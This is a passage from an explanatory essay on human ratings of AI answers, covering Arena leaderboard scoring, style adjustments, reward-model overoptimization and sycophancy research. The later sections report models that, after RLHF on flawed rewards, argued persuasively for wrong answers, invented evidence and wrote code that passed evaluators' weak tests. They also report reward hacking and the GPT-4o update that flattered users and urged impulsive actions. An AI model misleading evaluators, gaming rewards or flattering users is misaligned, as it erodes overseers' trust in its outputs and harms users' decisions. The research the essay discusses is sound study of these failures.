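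Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 1,000 to every score changes none of the predictions. Arena uses the chess convention, in which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On this scale, the gap of 1.10 becomes about 191 points. A gap of 17 points, which can separate models by several places on the leaderboard, means the higher-scoring model wins about 52 per cent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind such scores. The votes for each model must be a fair sample, and a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other. Preferences must also be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. If A beat C only 60 per cent of the time in the example above, no set of scores could reproduce all three results, and the computed scores would be a compromise.

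Large numbers of votes make the scores precise. In the example published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source scoring code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1,118 to 1,131. Such a narrow interval is evidence of reliability, because another batch of votes from similar people would probably give nearly the same score. It isn't evidence of validity, because if voters favour answers with bold text, another million votes will only measure that taste more precisely.

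### Adjusting for length and style

Analysts who suspect that voters reward length can add it to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* + *wz*)))

Here *z* is how much longer A's answer is than B's, in standard deviations, and *w* is the weight voters give to length. Suppose A wins 75 per cent of the time, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and *w* is 0.5. The 75 per cent win rate corresponds to a gap of 1.10, and length accounts for 0.50 of it. The remaining 0.60 corresponds to a win rate of about 65 per cent, which is the model's estimate of how often A would win if the answers were equally long.

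The analyst has to estimate *w* from the same votes, which works only if the difference in length varies across comparisons. If A's answers were always one standard deviation longer than B's, a gap of 1.10 with no effect of length would fit the votes just as well as a gap of 0.60 with a weight of 0.5. The estimate therefore depends on comparisons in which the difference was smaller or B's answer was longer, and it assumes that voters treat length the same way in all of them.

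Arena introduced an adjustment of this kind in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted for the length of each answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. They divided the difference between two answers on each feature by the total for both, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the strongest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Scale AI's rival leaderboard also adjusts for loading time, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, presumably because users may judge slow answers more harshly.

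The adjustment is wrong if the extra length carries useful content. Suppose A's answers to medical questions are longer because they end with a follow-up question, such as whether the father has had a fall. Users who vote for A because of that question are voting for better advice, but the regression attributes their votes to length and lowers A's win rate to 65 per cent. If the extra words were padding, the same votes and lengths would also produce 65 per cent, and the correction would be right. The regression can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't measure whether the extra words are useful.

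Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this, giving the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. They hoped to run randomized trials, which could vary length while holding the content fixed. Without such trials, it makes sense to publish the scores from before and after the adjustment, and to read some of the answers when the two differ greatly. If a model falls from first to tenth after the adjustment, its answers may be padded, or they may include explanations that other models' answers leave out.

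### Clinicians' votes in MedArena

MedArena uses the same method with voters who should know the subject. It verifies the credentials of American users but not of those abroad. A clinician types a question and sees answers from two randomly chosen models without their names. By 1 November 2025, 357 users had submitted 1,571 preferences among twelve models. Wu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came first, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but there were too few votes to be sure of that order. Companies have since replaced all three models, so the ranking now matters less than which qualities the clinicians preferred in an answer.

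The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. But once the regression included each model's score and other style features, the weight on length was only 0.12, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.32, so length could have had no effect or one large enough to matter. Bold text made an answer more likely to be preferred, and lists made it less likely.

Scores with and without the adjustment had a correlation of 0.96, so Wu and colleagues conclude that style doesn't drive the ranking. That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but the top-ranked model did change. The paper's text puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first after the adjustment, while a supplementary table that omits this model puts GPT-4o first. A hospital choosing a single system would care more about a change in the top-ranked model than about the correlation.

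Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their choices. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may still care a lot about accuracy, because when both answers seem accurate, the choice has to depend on something else. The best reasons gave much more information than a vote. One user explained that a model had invented a balloon-shaped structure in a slide that actually showed a tangle typical of Alzheimer's disease. Another pathologist can check that comment against the slide.

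Many of the other judgments must have been quicker, since the median time spent on a pair was 55 seconds. Two answers of typical length total roughly 1,300 words, which hardly anyone can read in under a minute, though some users may have read the answers as they appeared, before the clock started. Wu and colleagues warn that the site measures preference, not clinical correctness, so persuasive wrong answers could win too often.

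### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

Members of the public vote on Arena, and a high ranking can bring a company attention and customers. Singh and colleagues studied 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and argued that a few companies had an unfair advantage. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they disclose this. Arena also has a commercial interest in its reputation.

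"The Leaderboard Illusion" objects mainly to private testing on Chatbot Arena. It counts 27 private Meta variants on the site in the month before Meta released its Llama 4 models. A company that tests many variants can publish the best score and withhold the rest. Even if all the variants are equally good, their scores vary by luck, so the highest one will, on average, overstate the model's quality.

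To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. Two scores with this much uncertainty differ by about 12 points on average. But the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a company can exploit this noise by publishing only its best score. If a company tested 27 identical models, each measured about as precisely as these two, the best score would be roughly 20 points too high.

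The size of the advantage in practice is less certain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much Singh and colleagues let the variants differ in the simulation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. Arena is probably right that the gain from luck shrinks this way, provided new votes still count toward the score after the company has chosen a variant.

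Some of the gain isn't luck, however, because variants of a model do differ. Arena argued that helping companies find their best variant is good. This is true to the extent that Arena's voters reward quality, but a company that uses their votes to pick one of 27 variants also selects for whatever else they like, including length and formatting. As with the lease checklist, the score becomes weaker evidence once the producer can optimize for it.

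Singh and colleagues also found that models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, against 3.3 per cent for the startup Reka. The companies whose models appear most often collect the most data on what users ask. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that the benchmark has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The objection to the benchmark is reasonable, because the experiment shows that the data help with Arena's type of question but not how much they would raise a model's Arena score.

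Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to any company. Among other changes, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would mark the published score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

It has since corrected for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that users in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so it added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula. These corrections are easier to defend than the one for length, because an answer's position on the screen can't make the answer better.

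### The lens model

Length and formatting matter to voters partly because they are easy to see, whereas the truth of an answer usually isn't. In psychology's lens model, which goes back to work by Kenneth Hammond in 1955, a judge can't observe a quality directly, so she infers it from cues. The partner reading the lease memo can see its many citations, confident tone and tidy headings, but she has to look up the cases to know whether they are still good law.

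How well her judgment tracks quality depends on how closely the cues follow quality, how consistently she uses them, and whether she gives weight to the right ones. If she knows nothing beyond the cues, the correlation between her ratings and the true quality is the product of three correlations:

accuracy = predictability × consistency × match

Suppose the best possible use of the cues would predict quality with a correlation of 0.6. A rater applies her own weights to the cues with a consistency of 0.8, and her weights match the best ones at 0.5. Her ratings then correlate with quality at only 0.24, the product of the three figures, although none of them is especially low.

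AI systems probably make some familiar cues less predictive of quality. When a junior lawyer had to write every memo herself, clear organization and twenty citations suggested that she had spent time on it. A language model can write a similar-looking memo in seconds, whether or not the cases it cites are relevant. A partner who still gives these cues as much weight will then judge memos less accurately than before.

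Hosking and colleagues reported in 2024 that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. In the same year, Li, Zhou and colleagues compared votes from Chatbot Arena with 29 properties of the answers, as labelled by GPT-4-Turbo, in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. Voters disliked answers that admitted the model's limits and favoured answers that supported an opinion expressed in the user's question. When two answers were otherwise alike, the one with fewer severe errors won 63 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for moderate errors and 49 per cent for minor ones.

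These figures translate into likelihood ratios. If one of two answers has fewer severe errors, a vote for A makes A about 1.7 times as likely as B to be that answer. For minor errors the ratio is about 0.96, so the vote is almost no evidence. The figures come from models from 2023 and rely on GPT-4-Turbo to find the errors, although the researchers agreed with 85 per cent of the errors it detected. A model trained to predict such votes will tend to weight errors as the voters do. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), since July 2026 the site has used reward models based on its users' preferences to rank other models. Companies also train models on ratings, which can encourage sycophancy.

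### The PRISM reanalysis

Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked at the cues more closely in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026), a reanalysis of data from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. PRISM participants first rated how much various attributes of AI responses mattered to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then put questions to up to four models at a time and rated each response from 1 to 100. The reanalysis covered 29,347 responses from 21 models, rated by 1,396 participants. It compared only responses to the same prompt, so differences between people or questions couldn't explain the results.

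The researchers devised a text proxy, a feature that a program can compute, for each of seven attributes. For example, the proxy for being factual and informative was a count of numbers and capitalized words. They also measured five features that the survey hadn't mentioned, including length, formatting and refusal language (phrases in which a model declines or says that it is only an AI). An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, the largest difference for any feature. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points and refusal language with 2.1 fewer. Among the text proxies, relevance to the prompt had the strongest association, at 3.7 points.

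As a group, the features that the survey hadn't mentioned were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the text proxies were. The choice of model and the order of the responses explained 19.5 per cent of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the text proxies raised this to 22.6 per cent, adding the other features instead raised it to 23.1 per cent, and adding both raised it to 25.6 per cent. Most of the variation therefore came from something that the program didn't measure.

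The proxy for being factual had almost no relation to how factual participants thought a response was, whereas length was related to it. This doesn't show that people say they want facts but really want length. Participants may have been using length as a cue to how informative a response was, as the lens model predicts. They may also have been right to, since the median response was only 57 words long and a 100-word response can easily contain more useful information. Chen and colleagues had no independent measure of accuracy, so they couldn't tell how often the cue misled people.

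They also found that the match between what people say and what they reward depends on how one measures it. Participants who prioritised an attribute didn't, on average, favour responses that scored higher on its text proxy, but they did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments also gave less weight to length when rating other conversations, so they seem to have had some insight into their own tastes.

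### When raters want different things

Averaging raters' judgements into one score treats their disagreement as mostly noise around a common opinion. Suppose that a model with short answers wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with a model that writes long ones. Every user might choose the short answer 70 per cent of the time, or three-quarters of users might prefer short answers and choose them nine times in ten, while the rest prefer long ones and choose those nine times in ten. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.85 in both cases, but in the second a company could please far more people by offering both kinds of answer.

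The score can also hide a disagreement completely. For example, three groups of equal size might rank three models differently: the first A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three groups then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three models the same score and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, although no group is indifferent between any two of them.

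This problem is most familiar in fiction, where studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI stories match human ones. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that differences between readers explain much of the conflict. They combined five datasets, which together covered 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small model that used 17 features of the text, such as sentence length and changes in emotional tone, to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer. They then grouped readers by which features mattered most in the predictions.

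Two profiles emerged. Surface-focused readers, who were mostly not experts, gave more weight to readability and rich language. Holistic readers, who were mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story. Literature students fell into both groups. Across four of the datasets, the share of choices that favoured AI stories also fell sharply:

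| Readers | Human stories by | AI stories by | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.59% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 22.95% |
| Critics | Novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.12% |
| Critics and writers | Authors in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2.16% |

The table also shows why the explanation is incomplete. The critics compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, which were much better than the human writing the business students read, so the students might have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too. The profiles have a similar weakness, because each group read its own set of stories and a feature can help predict choices only if it varies within that set. To separate the effect of the reader from that of the text, Marco and colleagues would need critics and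 students to judge the same stories. The AI models are also old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The claim that readers differ in what they value is still plausible, and Hume made it about readers of different ages.

One response is to publish a score for each group of raters or each type of question. MedArena does this by specialty, but the samples quickly become too small. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads in neurology with 8 wins in 13 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance. Scoring for each individual is harder still. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much their participants valued length, but most people had rated only about six conversations, and estimates from the two halves of a person's conversations barely agreed. Personal information improved the prediction of a participant's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points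 from a better model of what people like in general.

Whoever publishes an average therefore decides how to mix the raters. A panel with equal numbers of critics and students will rank stories differently from one with one critic for every nine students. Neither mix is correct for every purpose, since a publisher of popular fiction and a literary prize jury would have good reasons to choose different panels.

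### The case for ratings

The strongest reason to ask users is that they know things about their needs that nobody else does. The daughter knows whether she understood the answer, whether it dealt with her worry and whether it was too long to read on a phone outside her father's room. An expert who scores the answer from a rubric has to guess at these things. Users also know when a refusal has left them without help. Their dislike of refusal language looks like a bias if the refusal was justified, but if the question was legitimate, they received no help and the low rating is accurate.

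Ratings can also capture qualities that nobody thought to list. Only about a third of the questions clinicians brought to MedArena resembled the factual questions in standard medical tests. Others asked for a letter appealing against an insurer's decision, or a simple explanation of a poor prognosis for a family. Clarity and presentation made up 60 per cent of the reasons clinicians gave for questions about communicating with patients, while depth and detail made up 75 per cent for documentation. A single rubric written in advance would probably have missed that difference, and probably nobody could write a complete list of criteria for a short story.

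This case is strongest for qualities that depend on the user's own experience, such as clarity, tone and enjoyment, and much weaker for facts the user asked about because she didn't know them. Since July 2026, Arena, whose business depends on its users' preferences, has also ranked models by the factual accuracy of their answers.

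## What happens when AI systems are trained to win approval

Companies use people's ratings to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a sample of a model's answers, and the company trains a reward model to predict their judgments, since asking people about every answer would cost too much. The language model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This produces a model whose answers people tend to approve of, but whether those answers are also better depends on why people approve.

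### Choosing the best-rated of sixteen

The simplest way to optimize for approval involves no training. A firm could have its model draft 16 versions of the lease memo and keep the one that the partner rates highest. Suppose that

rating = quality + appeal

where appeal is whatever raises the rating without making the memo better, such as a confident tone or a conclusion the client hoped for. Quality and appeal both average zero and follow normal distributions, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so

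expected quality of the chosen memo = 1.77 × correlation between rating and quality

| Appeal | Correlation of rating with quality | Appeal of chosen memo | Quality of chosen memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1, independent of quality | 0.71 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Standard deviation 2, independent of quality | 0.45 | +3.16 | +0.79 |
| Standard deviation 2, correlation of −0.6 with quality | −0.12 | +3.07 | −0.22 |

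When appeal varies as much as quality does, the chosen memo is well above average, though half of its high rating comes from appeal. When appeal varies twice as much, the memo is still better than average, but appeal accounts for four-fifths of the rating. In the last row, where appeal and quality are negatively correlated, the firm would do better to pick a memo at random. This can happen when the pleasing answer is wrong, for example when the client hopes to leave but the lease doesn't allow it.

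Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The first two rows suggest a milder version, in which the rating exaggerates the improvement but is still worth using. In the last row, the rating was misleading from the start, which a firm could have discovered by comparing some ratings with an expert's verdicts.

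Such a comparison can also miss the problem. Suppose the memos are as in the first row, except that one draft in 1,000 cites an invented case that settles everything in the client's favour. Its quality is −2 and its appeal is +10, so it is rated above any ordinary draft. These drafts are so rare that the correlation between rating and quality falls only from 0.71 to 0.68. Choosing the highest-rated of 16 drafts raises expected quality by 1.20, and choosing the highest-rated of 100 raises it by 1.41. But choosing the highest-rated of 1,000 lowers it by 0.42, because 63 per cent of the time at least one draft cites an invented case.

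In David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects, the exaggeration in the first two rows is regressional, while a breakdown at the extremes, such as the invented case, is extremal. A firm that picks from 16 drafts will rarely see an invented case, but training makes extremal effects more likely because whenever an invented case earns a high score, the model becomes more likely to write another.

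### Reward-model overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when a reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Measuring it is expensive because people have to keep judging true quality throughout. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on labels from the gold model. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

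The gold score rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. For choosing the best of *n* answers, it is

*K* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

or about 1.84 for the best of 16. Reinforcement learning moved the model further than best-of-*n* selection did for the same gain, but the proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way under both methods. An obvious safeguard is to penalize the model for moving too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that such a penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score.

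More human judgments should make the reward model more accurate, and so delay the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this helps. They treat the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, much like the 16 memos, and prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, *M* is the number of comparisons people have made, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. For the best of 16, the limit from *K* alone is 1.92 standard deviations, slightly more than the 1.77 that a perfect judge would achieve. Once *K* is larger than the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit, and only more data can, though slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the square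 root of log *M* by only 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, between those two figures and found the highest gold score that best-of-*n* selection could reach with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in *M* explained 57.1 per cent. A curve based on log *M* itself explained 99.0 per cent, so the returns clearly diminish for that proxy, but the exact formula is uncertain. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the preferences.

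No humans judged the answers in either study. Because the gold model is itself a language model, it may share weaknesses with the proxies, and an answer that both score too highly would look like an improvement. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new model, and they propose testing human preferences and actual training next.

A newer experiment, *Better Call Reward* (2026), did train a model on legal reasoning, deliberately rewarding surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, this reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and the model pushed against its token limit. Rewarding answers this way resembles a law partner rewarding memos for looking thorough. The experiment can't show how closely real partners' ratings resemble such a reward, because the researchers chose a poor one on purpose.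 The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as persisting across RLHF, methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and selection among finished answers.

### Training that makes errors harder to spot

If the outputs that fool a reward model are ones people would notice at once, like the list of common words that earned a good perplexity score, a human check at the end would catch the problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people could still tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones after it was trained to win approval.

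The study used two tasks with known answers. In question answering, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF. They didn't know which version had produced each output, and they earned more for correct decisions.

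For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments from this task and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

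| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases respectively, but the outputs were hardly more often correct, so approval became weaker evidence of correctness. Under the task-specific reward, even if evaluators had approved every correct answer, they would have been about 2.4 times as likely to approve a correct answer as an incorrect one before training, and about 1.5 times as likely after it.

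The evaluators' comments help explain the change. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which showed evaluators that something was wrong. After training, it argued consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code wrote a few tests instead, and the programs tended to pass them. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

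Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the models were trained, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the programs. When the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy rose and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than with the imperfect rewards. This points to the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, as the cause.

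The study is less persuasive about how large the effect is in other settings. Before any RLHF, the evaluators were already wrong about 42 per cent of the time on two-option questions, where random guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so they must have relied heavily on the argument. The programming reward was also deliberately weak, although it correlated with evaluators' judgments at 0.59, nearly as well as evaluators correlated with each other. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that more capable evaluators, or feedback more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong, might give different results. However, many ratings that companies rely on come from people who are even more rushed, much like the clinicians on MedArena.

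### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related failure occurred in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users more than the facts or their interests warranted. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

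Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for launch measured it. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the vague unease among some of its staff, and later described this as the wrong call.

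The A/B tests could provide only weak evidence of whether the update was more helpful or just more flattering, because users would probably have liked it in either case. The testers' unease was vaguer, but more likely to arise if the update was just more flattering. How much weight it deserved depends on how often testers felt the same way about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI doesn't give that figure.

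The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment is that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The case is good evidence that approval can rise while a model gets worse. It is only suggestive evidence that training on approval was the cause, because OpenAI's account describes no experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs data.

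### Sycophancy in personal advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophantic answers are and how they affect people. The study tested 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on three kinds of prompt: 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or otherwise problematic actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. All 2,000 posts were ones where readers had voted against the poster.

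On average, the models endorsed the person's actions in 51 per cent of the Reddit cases and 47 per cent of the problematic ones. The study's headline finding is that models affirm users "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. If so, the models would have endorsed the action about 87 per cent of the time on general advice, compared with 39 per cent for humans.

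The endorsements are often hard to recognize as flattery. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants then compared the effects of sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds. The Decoder shows two of these conversations. In one, the sycophantic chatbot supported a user's decision to leave a sister off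 a guest list. In the other, the non-sycophantic chatbot told a user that leaving a brother off one was unjustified and asked the user to consider the brother's view.

Participants who received sycophantic replies were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined conflicts and 10 per cent in the real ones. They were also more convinced that they had been right. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again.

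Some participants read the same replies in a warmer style or labeled as written by a human, but neither change significantly altered the effect on their judgment of the conflict. According to Stanford, participants also considered the two kinds of AI equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice the bias. Anat Perry, a psychologist who wrote the accompanying commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026), told Scientific American that she finds this lack of awareness scary.

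Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University replied in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, agreeing that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy but doubting the comparison with humans. According to the letter, as quoted in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, highly rated online comments and expert responses may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they are also likely to be sycophantic. A friend might well have taken the user's side. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues grant that any single human baseline is imperfect. They defend comparing the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, since people often treat AI as a neutral outside opinion, and report similar results with paid online workers as the baseline. Whether friends would respond more or less like the models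 remains an open question.

Meng's objection applies to the claim that models flatter more than people do, but not to the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI reply. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from the criticism in the non-flattering replies. The experiments also measured what people intended to do just after reading, not whether they later apologized. In the third experiment, no outsider had decided who was at fault. A participant who had done nothing wrong may have been right not to apologize, and might reasonably have rated the supportive chatbot higher. The first two experiments are better evidence that people can give bad advice high quality ratings, because the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

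### Approval alongside other evidence

Selecting for approval can improve quality, so critics can overstate the case against it. Choosing the partner's favourite improved quality in two of the three rows for the 16 memos, and Gao and colleagues found real gains before the decline. Approval may also be safe to use as long as it isn't the only target. Suppose a property lawyer gives each of the 16 memos a quick score, equal to its quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 2, and that these errors are unrelated to appeal. If appeal also has a standard deviation of 2 and is independent of quality, choosing by either the lawyer's score or the partner's rating alone raises quality by 0.79. Choosing by the sum of the two raises it by 1.02, because the partner's rating adds information to the lawyer's score.

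If the correlation between appeal and quality is −0.6, however, the sum raises quality by only 0.53. That is much better than using the rating alone, which lowers quality by 0.22, but the firm would have done better to ignore the partner. The reply therefore holds for questions where pleasing people and serving them are roughly independent, such as how to lay out a memo, but it is weaker for questions such as who was at fault in a quarrel. OpenAI's early diagnosis fits the second kind of question, since the company added approval to a reward signal that had worked better without it.

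Developers can also try to improve the reward model. One method is to train several reward models and discount a high score when their scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this remedy, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models without eliminating it. If the raters all shared a bias, for example, every reward model would learn it, so their scores would not differ. Another option is to stop training before quality falls, but finding that point requires a measure of quality that the training hasn't targeted.

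After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. It reported no test of this remedy. Delayed ratings should help when appeal fades faster than quality. If waiting a month reduces the standard deviation of appeal from 2 to 1, and appeal is independent of quality, the average gain in quality from choosing the highest-rated of 16 memos rises from 0.79 to 1.25. After a month, the client may also know whether the landlord's lawyers accepted the argument.

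Personal advice is harder to evaluate. Someone who followed a flattering reply and never apologized to their brother may still think a month later that the advice was good, and the brother doesn't get to rate it. Using how often users return as a measure of quality could make the problem worse, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more inclined to return to the sycophantic model. A fair test would collect immediate and delayed ratings of the same advice and compare both with the judgment of someone who has heard the other side.

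A more direct approach is to test for sycophancy and refuse to launch a model that fails. OpenAI said it would add such tests to its launch process, and would also block a launch if its experts had misgivings, even when the A/B tests looked good. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require similar audits. Sycophancy may not be technically difficult to reduce, since the Stanford team found that a model became more critical when it was simply made to begin its answer with "wait a minute". But Meng warns that a less agreeable model may seem less empathetic and attract fewer users. Models can also be trained to pass a sycophancy test, and one that learns to pass by disagreeing more often will contradict users who are right.

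## AI models as judges and how human ratings correct them

Tests for sycophancy, like most large comparisons of AI systems, require judging thousands of answers. Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs, as in HealthBench.

### How a judge is prompted

A developer gives the judge the user's question, one or two answers, and instructions on what to assess and how to reply. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. In one, the judge receives one answer and one criterion and returns true or false. In another, it receives the whole list of criteria and returns a fraction, such as 2/3. In a pairwise comparison, it receives two answers and returns "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". An ordinary program then extracts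 these replies and adds up the results.

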